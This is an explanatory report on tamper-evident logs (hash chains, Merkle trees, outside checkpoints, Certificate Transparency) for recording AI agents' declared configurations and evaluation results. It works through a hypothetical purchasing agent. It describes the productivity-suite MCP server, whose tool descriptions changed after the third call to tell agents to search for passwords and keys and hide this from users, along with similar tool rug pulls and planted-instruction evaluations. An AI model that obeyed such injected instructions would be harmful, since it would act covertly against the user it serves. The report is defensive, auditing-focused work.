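# Tamper-evident records of AI agent permissions and evaluation history

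## What a counterparty needs to check, and how tamper-evident logs work

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to take actions as well as produce text. It calls other software, sends messages, places orders and carries a task through many steps with little supervision. The organisation that runs the agent, its operator, sets its model, tools and spending limit, and decides which actions need a person's approval. A statement of those settings is the agent's declared configuration. Operators give such statements to counterparties (outsiders who deal with the agent), often with safety evaluation results, because counterparties cannot see the settings themselves. A counterparty may itself be an agent. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes markets in which agents delegate work to one another and buy skills they lack, and counts auditability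 among the safeguards such markets need.

A tamper-evident record, unlike a tamper-proof one, can still be altered by its keeper, but not without leaving a trace that someone else can find. Cryptographers began building such records around 1990 to date documents, and later applied them to server logs and to the certificates that identify websites. For AI agents, they would show whether an operator has quietly changed what it declared, but would give only indirect evidence of whether the declaration was true of the agent in the first place.

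In a hypothetical case, a supplier runs a purchasing agent, version 1.4.0, which orders parts on behalf of the supplier's customers. In February the supplier declares that a person approves every order above $500. It also declares that, in a safety evaluation, the agent obeyed 3 of the 200 malicious instructions that testers had hidden in the material it was reading. On 3 March someone at the supplier raises the approval limit to $50,000 and tells nobody. On 10 March a buyer deciding whether to let the agent order on its account looks up the declaration and finds a limit of $500.

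Because the buyer has the wrong limit, they also underestimate the harm a successful attack could do, even though the evaluation score of 3 in 200 is as accurate as before. Under the February settings, an attacker who got a malicious instruction past the agent could spend at most $500 per order without a person reviewing it. Since 3 March, that amount has been a hundred times higher.

Zhao (2026) argues in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that nobody can test a claim about an agent until it states which policy it refers to, which actions and dates it covers, what evidence would decide it and who produces that evidence. The supplier's sentence about approvals states none of these, and it combines a claim about a setting (the limit is $500) with a claim about conduct (a person approved each larger order). A declared configuration is evidence about the setting because, according to Zhao, it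 can show what an agent could do, but only a record of the run shows what the agent did. In Zhao's example, a firm's agent emails documents, and the firm claims that a person approves every external email. The configuration includes an approval step, but it contains no emails, so it cannot settle whether a person approved every external email sent in March.

### How a record can mislead

A buyer who relies on the supplier's record can end up with a false belief in six ways, and they call for different defences.

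| What goes wrong | In the case of the purchasing agent |
|---|---|
| The operator edits a past entry | After a disputed order, the supplier rewrites the February entry so that it gives a limit of $50,000 |
| The operator deletes an entry, or never makes it | The supplier does not record the change of 3 March, or removes an earlier evaluation with a worse score |
| Different readers get different versions | The buyer sees a limit of $500 while the supplier's insurer sees $50,000 |
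| The operator presents an old entry as current | The supplier has recorded the change, but sends the buyer the February entry |
| The entry was false when the operator wrote it | 30 of the 200 planted instructions succeeded, and the supplier wrote 3 |
| The entry is true of a different agent | An agent with a $500 limit runs on a test server, and the one that takes the buyer's orders has other settings |

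Nobody recorded the change of 3 March, and the agent no longer matches the February entry. The supplier left that entry as it was, so a buyer who tests it for alterations will correctly find none. But suppose that in April the agent places an order for $40,000 without approval and the buyer refuses to pay. A tamper-evident record becomes useful at this point, because the supplier would now gain from changing the February entry to read $50,000.

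### Quiet changes that came to light

One such change occurred on 14 May 2025, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, when someone altered the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X. A system prompt is the set of standing instructions that an operator gives a model before any user's message. Users saw Grok repeatedly bring up "white genocide" in South Africa before xAI published an explanation, which The Decoder (2025) dates to 16 May. In a statement reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, the company said that the change was unauthorised and that it directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

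It was the second such episode in four months. In February 2025, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025), Grok briefly censored sources that discussed Elon Musk and Donald Trump spreading misinformation, and an xAI co-founder blamed an employee who had pushed an unapproved prompt change. Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025) reported that someone bypassed xAI's review process for prompt changes in May, and that the company did not disclose who. xAI responded by publishing Grok's prompts on the code-hosting site GitHub, tightening its reviews and promising a round-the-clock monitoring team. Publication helps because anyone can now keep a dated copy of the prompts and compare it with later ones. But it does not establish that the bot on X runs the published prompt, and an employee who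 can bypass a review can presumably also bypass a publishing step.

The other well-documented cases concern tools. Many agents reach outside software through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard under which a tool server sends the agent a list of its tools with a description of each. The agent's model uses those descriptions to choose its actions, so whoever writes a description can include instructions to the model. On 12 August 2026 Fogel (2026), in *Deadbugz*, described an MCP server built to exploit this. The server, named productivity-suite, offered tools for formatting and summarising text. It counted each client's calls and, after the third, returned different descriptions, which instructed the agent to look for passwords, access keys and command histories and to hide the search from the user.

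The campaign seems to have been caught early. A single GitHub account had submitted 23 proposals to add the server to other people's projects or list it in directories, all within 74 minutes on 10 August. When Fogel's team at Pillar Security reviewed them, 19 were closed, four were still open, and none had been merged through GitHub. Fogel recommends that the software connecting an agent to its tools should store a fingerprint of each tool definition when it is approved, and ask for approval again if the definition changes. The fingerprint has to cover the descriptions that reach the model. The malicious text was in the server's public source code from the beginning, so a fingerprint of the source code would have matched before and after the third call.

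Fogel also cites precedents. In April 2025 the firm Invariant Labs demonstrated a harmless-looking tool whose description later changed to steer an agent into sending a user's WhatsApp history to an attacker. Later that year a counterfeit package called postmark-mcp gained users before an update made it secretly copy outgoing email. Practical DevSecOps' *What is a Rug Pull Attack in MCP?* describes a related flaw in how the code editor Cursor handled approvals. Researchers at Check Point found that Cursor kept trusting a tool configuration the user had approved, even after someone had swapped the command behind it.

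In the tool cases, the agent's operator may know no more than the counterparty. The supplier could honestly list its purchasing agent's tools in February, and a tool vendor could make the list misleading in March by changing a tool but not its name.

### Hashes, signatures and chains

The simplest of the cryptographic tools behind tamper-evident records is the hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short value of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, the usual choice, produces a 32-byte hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody can feasibly find two different files that share one. If the buyer keeps the hash of the February declaration, the supplier cannot later pass off a version that reads $50,000 as the original, because the buyer will hash the new file and get a different value. The supplier can also commit to a document without revealing it. For example,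 it can give out the hash of a confidential system prompt today and show the prompt only if a dispute arises.

The hash depends on a file's exact bytes, so listing the same settings in a different order changes it, and the parties need to agree on a fixed format. Hash functions also become less secure over time. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019) notes that SHA-1 was a reasonable choice in 1995, but that researchers broke it in 2017 by producing two different files with the same hash. It predicts that SHA-256 will eventually be broken too.

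A digital signature links the declaration to the supplier. The supplier signs the declaration with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify that the holder of the private key signed exactly those bytes. The supplier then cannot easily deny the declaration. But the signature does not prove when the supplier signed. In April the supplier can write a second declaration with a limit of $50,000, date it February and sign it too. Both signatures will verify, and a stranger cannot tell which declaration existed in February.

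A hash chain puts the entries in order. Each link is the hash of the previous link together with the new entry. Write H for the hash function and suppose the supplier's log has three entries, namely the February declaration (X1), the evaluation result (X2) and a later software update (X3):

```
C1 = H(X1)
C2 = H(C1, X2)
C3 = H(C2, X3)
```

If the supplier edits X1, C1 changes, which changes C2, which changes C3. Anyone who holds the old C3 can see that an earlier part of the log has changed. The same happens if the supplier removes an entry or inserts one between two others.

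The protection depends entirely on someone other than the supplier holding the old C3. The supplier has all the entries and the hash function is public, so it can edit X1 and recompute every later link in moments, producing a chain as consistent as the first. An outsider therefore cannot tell from a chain kept only on the operator's machines whether the operator has edited it. Zhao applies this to operators' common claim that their logs are complete and tamper-proof. To test the claim, an auditor has to compare the log with a checkpoint that another party holds, and check its completeness against a record that the agent does not write. No evidence can establish that the log is tamper-proof.

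A second weakness of chains is the amount of data needed to check an entry. To verify that X1 belongs to a chain whose latest link is C3, the buyer needs every entry in between, or at least its hash. This is negligible for three entries. But Crosby and Wallach (2009) calculated in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* that, in a log of 80 million events, checking one randomly chosen event would require sending 40 million hashes on average, or about 800 megabytes.

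### Trees, checkpoints and two kinds of proof

A Merkle tree, which the cryptographer Ralph Merkle introduced in 1979, removes most of that work. For example, a log shared by several operators might hold eight entries on 10 March, with the supplier's February declaration as entry 3. The log hashes each entry, giving h1 to h8. It then hashes those values in pairs, so that h12 = H(h1, h2), and keeps hashing the results in pairs until one value remains.

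```
                        root
               /                    \
          h1234                      h5678
         /     \                    /     \
      h12       h34              h56       h78
     /   \     /   \            /   \     /   \
    h1   h2   h3   h4          h5   h6   h7   h8
```

The top hash, or root, depends on every entry below it. The log signs a short statement, called a checkpoint, containing its current size (8) and the root. Whoever keeps a checkpoint holds a commitment to the log's entire contents at that moment, in well under a kilobyte.

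Now the buyer wants to know that the declaration in front of it really is entry 3. The log supplies three hashes: h4, h12 and h5678. The buyer does the rest:

1. Hash the text of the declaration, which gives h3.
2. Hash h3 with h4, which gives h34.
3. Hash h12 with h34, which gives h1234.
4. Hash h1234 with h5678, and compare the result with the root in the checkpoint.

If the two agree, the declaration is in the log. Had anyone altered the $500 in the text, the very first step would give another value, and the difference would carry through to the top. The three supplied hashes are an inclusion proof. They take up 96 bytes, and the buyer has not had to read any of the other seven entries. (Real systems also mark the input differently for entries and for pairs of hashes, so that nobody can present a pair of hashes as if it were an entry.)

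Each doubling of the log adds one level to the tree and one hash to the proof. In a log of about a million entries (2^20, or 1,048,576), a proof needs 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. Zhang (2026), in *Right to History*, built a log of this type for AI agents' actions and measured proofs of 448 bytes at 10,000 entries, which matches the expected 14 hashes.

An inclusion proof ties an entry to one checkpoint but does not connect that checkpoint to earlier ones. A dishonest log operator could therefore sign one history on 1 March and a different one on 10 March, and inclusion proofs would verify against each. A consistency proof detects this. Suppose the buyer, or someone the buyer trusts, saved the 1 March checkpoint, when the log had six entries and its root was H(h1234, h56). By 10 March the log has eight entries and its root is H(h1234, H(h56, h78)). The operator sends h1234, h56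 and h78. The buyer recomputes the old root from the first two hashes and the new root from all three. If both match the signed checkpoints, the first six entries are unchanged and in the same order, and the operator has only added entries after them.

If the log's keeper helps the supplier change entry 3 to $50,000 in April, they must also change h3, and therefore h34 and h1234. A proof that starts from the altered h1234 cannot reproduce the root of 1 March. The change would go undetected only if they found a second file with the same hash as the first, which the hash function rules out, or if nobody had kept the old checkpoint.

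The same principle applies when log sizes are not powers of two, but the bookkeeping is more complicated. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* works through the step from 7 entries to 13, which takes six hashes. The tutorial also describes how a careful reader's software should check the log. The software remembers the size and root of the latest log it has seen. Before accepting a newer entry, it fetches the current checkpoint, checks a consistency proof from the remembered log to the current one, and only then verifies the inclusion proof. If either proof fails, it raises an alarm. Once a log has shown this reader a false history, it must keep showing that reader a history consistent with it. This makes exposure more likely, because a single comparison with another reader's checkpoint is enough to reveal that the histories differ.

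With these tools the buyer can detect an edit or a deletion, provided that a checkpoint from before the change has survived outside the operator's control. But an old entry can still be presented as current. Suppose the supplier had logged its 3 March change as entry 8. The inclusion proof for entry 3, which declares $500, would still verify because that entry remains in the log. The proof would not show that entry 8 had replaced it.

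The buyer could read the whole log, but Crosby and Wallach describe a method that requires less reading, called Merkle aggregation. Each entry carries a label, such as the name of the agent it concerns. Each point higher in the tree carries the combined labels of everything beneath it, and the hashes cover the labels too. When the buyer asks for every entry about the purchasing agent, the log returns entries 3, 5 (the evaluation) and 8, along with hashes for the parts of the tree it left out. The buyer can verify that the label on each omitted part, such as the one under h12, doesn't include the purchasing agent. Hiding entry 8 would require falsifying a label, and the root would then no longer match. The scheme assumes that whoever adds an entry labels it honestly. If a supplier filed its change under another agent's name, the search would miss it.

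Hashes can reveal changes to an entry only after the supplier has written it. They cannot recover an entry the supplier never made, reveal that 30 malicious instructions succeeded when the supplier recorded 3, or show that the agent taking orders is not the agent in the entry.

### From time-stamps to untrusted loggers

The designers of these systems knew this, and they stated openly in the early papers whom they were defending against. The adversary is different in each paper.

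*How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) starts from the laboratory notebook. An inventor writes dated entries one after another on numbered, sewn-in pages, leaving no gaps, and a notary may stamp the book from time to time, so it is hard to insert an idea later without leaving signs. Digital files have no such pages. A service could keep a dated copy of every document instead, but the paper lists three problems with this: the service can read the documents, storage grows without limit, and copies get corrupted or lost. Clients can avoid these problems by sending only hashes and getting back a signed, dated receipt, but the service can still collude with a client and sign a false date.

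They linked the receipts. Each receipt contains the sequence number, the time, the client's identity and the hash of the client's document, along with the corresponding details from the previous receipt. The client then learns who made the next request. Anyone who doubts a time-stamp can ask that next client for the next receipt, which should contain the doubted document's hash, and can continue along the chain until satisfied. The service cannot back-date a document, because other clients already hold the receipts that would have to mention it. The only remaining fraud is to fabricate a chain of receipts longer than the most suspicious challenger would check.

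Haber and Stornetta also proposed a scheme with no central service. The document's hash selects, in effect at random, k other clients who must sign and date it. A forger has to keep trying variants of the document until the hash selects only accomplices, which would take about a trillion attempts if half of all clients were corrupt and k were 40. Both schemes rely for their security on other people holding evidence, which the cryptography makes small and easy to compare. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992) added trees of hashes to reduce the storage and computation needed to keep and verify the receipts.

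Two remarks in the 1991 paper also apply to agents. The first is about documents that nobody recognizes as compromising until long after they are written. If a company routinely time-stamps everything, then by the time it learns which documents hurt it, it can no longer change them undetected. This works well for approval limits, because the supplier cannot know when it logs a limit which order will end in a dispute, but poorly for evaluation scores, because the supplier knows whether a score is embarrassing before logging it.

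If someone breaks the hash function, every time-stamp issued with it comes into question, whereas a completed payment stays valid even if someone later breaks the payment system's cipher. Haber and Stornetta propose that the holder renew old receipts by time-stamping them again under a new hash function while the old one is still secure. An operator whose evaluation history must remain credible for ten years should plan to do this at least once.

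Schneier and Kelsey's *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, a 1998 conference paper published in a journal as *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999), describes a way to stop an attacker who takes over a machine from rewriting its earlier log entries undetected. The design combines a hash chain with a secret key that changes at every entry. The machine uses the current key to compute a keyed fingerprint of the chain, then replaces the key with its own hash and erases the old one. Because hashes can't be reversed, an intruder who arrives after entry 1,000 finds the key for entry 1,001 but can't work back to the key for entry 999. A separate, trusted machine that received the first key at the start can recompute all the later ones and verify the whole log.

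This has limits, according to the paper. Once an attacker controls the machine, it will log whatever the attacker likes. Only write-once hardware or a printer can prevent the attacker from deleting entries. The trusted machine can detect the deletion, but only when the two machines next communicate. Even the last entry is at risk if the attacker gets in before the machine has replaced the key. Kelsey wrote more generally, in a mailing-list message that Travis H. (2006) passed on in *Interesting bit of a quote*, that such logs "only work if the logging machine is honest when the logs are written".

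That caveat is decisive for the purchasing agent, because the supplier has run the machine since the first entry. It could have kept a copy of the first key and used it to produce a new log with valid fingerprints. The 1998 design protects an honest supplier against an outsider or an employee who gains access later, and something like the Grok incident may well be the right comparison. A buyer who doubts the supplier itself gets little from the design unless some other party received the log, or its latest chain value, before the supplier had a reason to cheat. Schneier and Kelsey suggested a step in that direction, in which several machines enter one another's latest chain values in their own logs, so that rewriting one log means rewriting the others.

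In Crosby and Wallach's model, a single untrusted logger writes and signs the entire log. Clients send it events, and auditors challenge it to prove that it has behaved correctly. The log is tamper-evident if an entry must be identical under two checkpoints whenever an auditor has a valid consistency proof between them and valid inclusion proofs for that entry number under each. Earlier tree structures could show that an entry belonged to a given snapshot, and Crosby and Wallach added an efficient proof that each later snapshot preserves the entries in earlier ones.

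They tested a prototype on four million log events from 13 of their department's servers at Rice University, replayed 20 times to make 80 million. A proof for a randomly chosen event was about 3 kilobytes, compared with the 800 megabytes that a hash chain might need. The proof was larger than 27 hashes alone would be, partly because it also carried the labels for searching. The prototype took in 1,750 events a second on one processor core. Computing signatures took 83 per cent of the time, and moving that work elsewhere raised the rate to 10,500 events a second, or 1.1 terabytes of log data a week. The servers in the trial had been producing about ten events a second. The prototype could generate 8,600 proofs a second for recent events still in memory, but only 32 a second for events scattered across the whole log on disk.

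An operator that changes an agent's settings a few times a month will never come near these limits, so computing load is a weak reason not to keep such a log. The harder requirement is getting people to check it. "If the log is never examined, then tampering cannot be detected," Crosby and Wallach write. At least one auditor must be honest, and clients must pass each checkpoint to auditors as soon as they receive it, before they or the logger have any reason to change their account of events. If the logger knows that nobody will ever audit a checkpoint, it can tamper freely with the entries that checkpoint covers.

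Engineers at Google later built the public logs for web certificates on this structure, and research on faster versions continues. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025), for example, presents one such auditing system. Zhang's system uses the same tree for AI agents that run on a person's own computer. It records about 400 actions a second and holds certain actions until a human approves them. It withstands an agent that tries to rewrite history through the system's own interface, but an owner with full administrative control can still stop the program, alter the stored entries and rebuild the tree. Zhang places that owner outside the threat model, but in the purchasing case the owner is the supplier.

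## The case for a sealed log kept by the operator

In the cheapest design, the supplier keeps the log and shows it to buyers who ask. Software inside or beside the purchasing agent records settings, approvals and orders as they happen and links the entries in a hash chain, which the supplier can also sign. Only the supplier has to run anything, and free software can already do most of these tasks.

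### Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit

Microsoft (2026) announced its open-source Agent Governance Toolkit in April. When an agent tries to use a tool, the toolkit checks the action against the operator's rules, then allows it, blocks it or refers it to a person, and logs the decision. The toolkit attaches to the extension points of common agent frameworks such as LangChain and CrewAI, so operators don't have to rewrite their agents.

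Microsoft's design record for the log, *ADR-0017*, sets four requirements. The log must reveal any change to a past entry, and it must let a verifier prove that a particular entry was at a particular position. A verifier must be able to check the log offline, without access to the system that produced it. Logging must add less than a millisecond to each decision, because the agent waits while the toolkit decides. The engineers rejected a blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers keep in agreement, as too slow and too complex to run. They chose a SHA-256 hash chain, which the operator can keep alone.

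Microsoft's draft *AGT Audit and Compliance Specification* requires each chained entry to have an identifier, a timestamp, an event type, the agent's identity, the action, the previous entry's hash and its own hash. Operators may add the outcome, the rule that applied, the policy version and the approver's identity.

In version 1.0 of the specification, the hash does not cover the approver's identity, which matters more than almost anything else in the purchasing agent's entry. It covers only nine fields: the identifier, time, event type, agent, action, resource, outcome, previous hash and a free-form data field. Anyone who can write to the file could change who approved a $40,000 order, or which version of the policy was in force, and the chain would still verify. Microsoft warns verifiers about this and plans to cover both fields in version 1.1. Until then, a careful operator can copy the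 approver and the limit into the data field.

To verify the log, a program goes through the entries in order, recomputes each hash from the nine fields, and compares it with the stored one. It then checks that the entry's "previous hash" matches the hash of the entry before it, and reports an error if anything doesn't match. The toolkit also builds a Merkle tree over the entries, so the supplier can prove to a buyer that a single entry is in the log without handing over the rest.

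The basic chain has no signatures, but the toolkit offers two ways to add a key. Microsoft's *Tutorial 04 — Audit Logging & Compliance* sets up a log file in which each entry has a fingerprint computed with a secret key. Anyone who can check a fingerprint can also forge one, so this suits the operator's internal checks better than a buyer's. Microsoft's *Tutorial 33 — Offline-Verifiable Decision Receipts* covers tool calls and uses ordinary digital signatures, which a buyer can check without being able to forge them.

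According to Microsoft, the log records what an agent attempted and whether the toolkit allowed it, but not what happened next. For example, an entry for an allowed order does not show that the order reached the seller.

### Two open formats

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common log format for agents, partly to meet the EU AI Act's logging duties. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical standards. Internet-Drafts lapse after six months unless renewed, and most carry no endorsement. Brian Kuan, who used to work at the compliance company Vanta, wrote *halo-record*, a small open-source recorder with its own format. The three designs differ in how much each entry must contain.

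| Design | What every entry contains |
|---|---|
| Agent Governance Toolkit | Identifier, time, event type, agent, action, previous hash, own hash |
| Agent Audit Trail (August 2026 revision) | Identifier, time, agent, agent version, session, action type, action details, outcome, trust level, recording phase, previous record's identifier, previous record's hash |
| halo-record | Own hash, previous record's hash, a tag showing how the software collected the evidence |

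In Sharif's format, the hash covers the entire previous record, including its optional fields and any signature, so changing an approver's name would break the chain. The trust level shows how thoroughly others have verified the agent's identity. The recording phase, added in August, shows whether the recorder wrote the entry before, during or after the action. Sharif added it because a log written afterwards cannot show that a check stopped anything. The recorder must now write the entry before the action for any refusal, any decision to refer something to a person, and any payment by a system that the EU classes as high-risk.

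Each session should also open with a hash of the agent's configuration and a list of its enabled tools. This could have caught the supplier's change of 3 March. If the hashed configuration included the approval limit, the next session would have opened with a different hash.

The format has two weaknesses. First, each session starts a new chain, so removing a whole session usually breaks no link. Second, when privacy law requires an operator to erase a record, the operator replaces it with a marker that carries the old record's hash, and verifiers accept the resulting break. Nobody has to sign the marker, so a person with write access could erase an awkward approval in the same way, and a reader would see that a record was gone but not who removed it.

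### What the design does well

A sealed log works best against someone who wants to change it but doesn't control it. An engineer who raised the approval limit without permission may be able to edit one database row but not every later entry. If the entries are signed with a key that another team holds, even full access to the file isn't enough to hide the change. The same applies to an intruder or the agent itself. Microsoft forbids agents to write directly to the log's storage and recommends a separate logging service for operators that run several agents in production. However, the toolkit's convenient integration with Microsoft's own agent framework, as Microsoft (2026) described it in May, can weaken this separation because it runs the chained log in the same process as the agent.

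The toolkit's designers had these adversaries in mind. Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit Threat Model* lists log tampering as a threat and hash chains as a defence. The risks it lists as remaining include overly permissive policies and hurried human approvals, but not an operator that falsifies its own log.

Deleting entries from the middle breaks the chain, but someone can cut off the newest entries without a key. *arcaeon ledger*, the documentation of a similar tool, warns that the shorter chain still verifies.

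The supplier also needs no outside service, so competitors cannot learn from the log how often the supplier changes its agent or what its customers buy. A buyer or a court can check an exported copy on a laptop with no network connection, even after the supplier has shut the agent down.

A sealed log takes little computing time or storage. Sharif reports that, on ordinary hardware, a record takes about 0.1 milliseconds to put into a standard form, 0.01 milliseconds to hash and one to two milliseconds to sign. An agent that writes 10,000 records a day would fill 3.6 to 7.2 gigabytes in a year, before compression.

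For many operators the most likely threats are a careless administrator, a resentful employee and a compromised agent, and a sealed log handles all three reasonably well. It also makes dishonesty by the operator harder to excuse. An operator can call a change to one row of an ordinary log a correction, but changing a sealed log may mean recomputing and re-signing thousands of entries, which nobody does by accident. Kuan told Zorz (2026), in *Halo-record*, that vendors adopt such logs because "it closes deals", though the adopters so far are mostly engineers and security researchers trying out the software.

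### How an operator rewrites the chain

The design fails when the supplier itself wants to change the log. Suppose that on 10 March the log held the three entries from the earlier example. In April, after the disputed order, the supplier changes the first entry and reruns the logging software on all three. The short values below are invented stand-ins for 64-character hashes.

| Entry | Text on 10 March | Hash on 10 March | Text in April | Hash in April |
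|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Approval limit $500 | 7a1c | Approval limit $50,000 | c3f0 |
| 2 | 3 of 200 attacks succeeded | e04b | Unchanged | 19ae |
| 3 | Software update | 52d9 | Unchanged | 8b67 |

The supplier then signs the new entries with the same key as before and keeps the old dates. Every hash in the April version is correct, every link matches and every signature is valid, so the verification program reports no problem. Signatures stop other people from rewriting the log, but the supplier can still rewrite it because it owns the key. Microsoft acknowledges that the chain doesn't protect against someone replacing the whole chain, which only an outside anchor can reveal.

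Kuan, by contrast, argues in *halo-record* that an operator holding its own chain can prove that nobody edited or reordered the entries, but not that none are missing, because it could delete a bad day and re-seal the rest. When Kuan, posting as brian_kuan, presented the project on Hacker News in *Show HN*, a reader asked why the operator couldn't also edit or reorder entries and then re-seal the chain. It could, because rebuilding a halo-record chain, like verifying one, takes no secret. Without an outside copy, the chain therefore can't prove that its owner hasn't edited, reordered or deleted entries.

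Now suppose that on 10 March the supplier had given an outsider one line with the log's entry count, three, and its latest hash, 52d9. In April the outsider, or anyone who trusts the outsider, asks for the log, recomputes the hashes up to entry 3 and gets 8b67. The mismatch exposes the rewrite, and the supplier cannot hide it by adding entries, because the checker knows from the count to compare the hash at entry 3.

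The mismatch proves that the history changed, but not which entry changed or what it originally contained. To prove the limit was $500, the buyer also needs the original entry and proof that it belonged to the March log. The toolkit's inclusion proofs can provide that proof if the buyer requested one in March and the outsider holds the tree's top hash.

### Lodging checkpoints with outsiders

Supporters of operator-kept logs therefore propose that the operator keep the log and send outsiders only its checkpoints. Outsiders see a count and a hash, but learn nothing about the supplier's limits or customers.

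A timestamping service is the most established recipient. Under a protocol from 2001, it returns a signed, dated token for each hash, much like the receipts that Haber and Stornetta described. A supplier that rewrites its log in April can get an April token for the new version, but an honest service will not issue one dated March. Sharif recommends such tokens for agents at the higher trust levels. Each request takes 50 to 200 milliseconds, far too long for a toolkit that must decide within one millisecond, but the supplier can send a single checkpoint every hour or day while the agent keeps working. The objections that ruled out a blockchain for every entry are also much weaker here. A public ledger that received one hash a day would not delay the agent's decisions, and would remove the need to trust a single timestamping service not to sign a false date for a client.

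Neither method shows that a checkpoint belongs to the supplier's only log. The supplier could start two logs in February, one showing a limit of $500 and the other $50,000, have both timestamped every day, and produce whichever one suited it in April. Both would have genuine dates. Preventing this requires the supplier to commit in advance to one series of checkpoints, either with an outsider that accepts only one series for each log or with the buyer.

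The supplier can still rewrite anything it has logged since the last checkpoint, so the interval between checkpoints matters too. With daily checkpoints, it could make the record of a bad order look better until the end of the day. A supplier might also stop sending checkpoints. brian_kuan replied to the critics on Hacker News that a missed checkpoint is visible, but conceded that the arrangement works only if customers or regulators demand it. Another reader thought the main difficulty was that no well-known organisation offers to hold the checkpoints. Kuan hopes to fund halo-record by selling that service, according to Zorz.

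The specification for Microsoft's toolkit lets operators send checkpoints to blockchains, timestamping services or transparency logs, but in the current preview the function that should send them only marks them as "local". Microsoft suggests that operators publish the top hash for outside auditors, but they would have to arrange this themselves.

### What the buyer learns

Without an outside checkpoint, a buyer who examines a signed log on 10 March learns that the supplier vouches for this version and that nobody without the supplier's key has edited it since the supplier signed it. This is useful if the buyer mainly fears rogue employees. But the buyer cannot tell whether an entry dated February existed in February, and if the supplier shows a different signed log in April, that log will also pass verification.

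The buyer can improve its position with almost no effort by saving the latest signed checkpoint. If the supplier later signs a different history of the same log, the buyer can show an arbitrator two contradictory signed statements. If the checkpoint were unsigned, the supplier could claim that the buyer had made it up. The buyer should also save the text of the declaration, because the toolkit by default deletes entries after 90 days and keeps only their hashes. In a dispute that began in June, the supplier might no longer have the February entry.

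With a checkpoint from 10 March, the supplier can't change the $500 limit to $50,000 without detection. The buyer would still have missed the unlogged change of 3 March. A recorder that hashed the configuration at the start of each session could have revealed that change if the supplier had run it honestly and shown the buyer those entries. Sharif prefers a recorder independent of the agent, but that doesn't guarantee honest records, since the operator may run both. In the draft's example, the payment agent and the gateway that records its actions have addresses at the same company. A hash chain seals whatever the recorder writes, and in at least one experiment false records passed verification.

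The March checkpoint also would not protect the record of the $40,000 order in April, because the supplier could add an invented approval to that entry before it lodged the next checkpoint. A buyer that wants protection for individual orders would have to ask for a new signed checkpoint with each order confirmation.

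## The case for public logs: how web certificates are monitored

A supplier that keeps its own log can rewrite anything it has added since an outsider last saved a checkpoint. Public logs reduce that risk because outside organisations hold the entries and anyone can read them. Websites already depend on such logs through a system called Certificate Transparency. Organisations such as Google and Cloudflare publish the certificates that identify websites, and Chrome rejects certificates without evidence of logging.

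A certificate is a signed file that ties a public key to a domain name for a limited time. When a buyer opens the supplier's ordering site, the site presents its certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key. A company called a certificate authority signs the certificate after checking that the applicant controls the domain. Browser makers decide which authorities to trust. In general, any trusted authority can issue a certificate for any domain, even if the domain's owner has never dealt with that authority.

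### The DigiNotar break-in

In 2011 an intruder exploited this against Google's users in Iran by breaking into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority trusted by browsers worldwide. Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues (2012) reconstructed the attack in *Black Tulip*, a report by the security firm Fox-IT. The intruder got into DigiNotar's web servers on 17 June, reached the part of the network that issued certificates on 1 July, and created the first false certificate on 10 July. Fox-IT identified 531 false certificates, including one that covered every Google subdomain.

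To use the Google certificate, the attackers probably corrupted the system that translates domain names into network addresses, so that people who typed Google's address reached the attackers' machines. Most browsers accepted the false certificate because DigiNotar had signed it. Fox-IT counted 298,140 affected internet addresses, 95 per cent of them in Iran, but this is only a rough guide to the number of people affected.

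DigiNotar detected the intrusion on 19 July and revoked the false certificates it knew about, but kept the break-in secret. According to Bits of Freedom's *DigiNotar breach leads to grave security concerns* (2011), the company admitted the breach only after someone in Iran saw a warning while logging in to Gmail and posted about it on a forum. The contents of the Google certificate became public on 28 August, seven weeks after the intruder made the first false certificate.

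Even then, DigiNotar could not list everything the intruder had issued. It kept its logs on servers the intruder controlled, and Hoogstraaten and colleagues found signs of tampering, so a log with no suspicious entries did not prove that nothing had happened. They also found serial numbers that matched no certificate in the company's records. All of DigiNotar's certificates ended up on blacklists and the company went bankrupt, as De Tomas Colatin recounts in *DigiNotar (2011)*.

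Investigators could have used a hash chain with outside checkpoints to detect that someone had altered old records, but it would not have alerted Google in July that a stranger held a certificate for its domain.

### One certificate's path

*Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013) proposed logging certificates publicly so that anyone could audit the certificate authorities. Suppose the supplier wants a certificate for its ordering site.

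1. The supplier applies to a certificate authority, which checks that the supplier controls the domain.
2. The authority signs a precertificate, a draft that browsers will not accept, and submits it to several public logs.
3. Each log returns a signed certificate timestamp. This commits the log's operator to adding the certificate to its Merkle tree within a fixed period, called the maximum merge delay. The usual limit was 24 hours.
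4. The authority puts the timestamps into the final certificate, signs it and sends it to the supplier.
5. When a buyer visits the site, Chrome checks the timestamps as well as the authority's signature.
6. Monitors, which are services that read the logs, alert the supplier to any new certificate for its domain.

A timestamp gives weaker assurance than an inclusion proof, because the log's operator signs it before the certificate has to be in the tree. This lets the authority issue the certificate immediately. Anyone who holds the timestamp can later request an inclusion proof, and if the operator cannot supply one, Laurie and colleagues treat that as evidence that the log has malfunctioned. They put this check after the connection so that it would not slow down browsing. But with a 24-hour limit for adding certificates to the tree, an attacker could use a false certificate for most of a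 day before it appeared in a log.

Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* requires two timestamps inside a certificate that lasts up to 180 days and three inside one that lasts longer. The timestamps must come from at least two log operators. Chrome will not validate a certificate that does not meet these conditions. Hardenize's *Certificate Transparency Policies Diverge with Apple's Update* explains that certificate authorities originally had no formal duty to log, but Chrome had so many users that logging became effectively compulsory once Chrome began enforcing the rule in May 2018.

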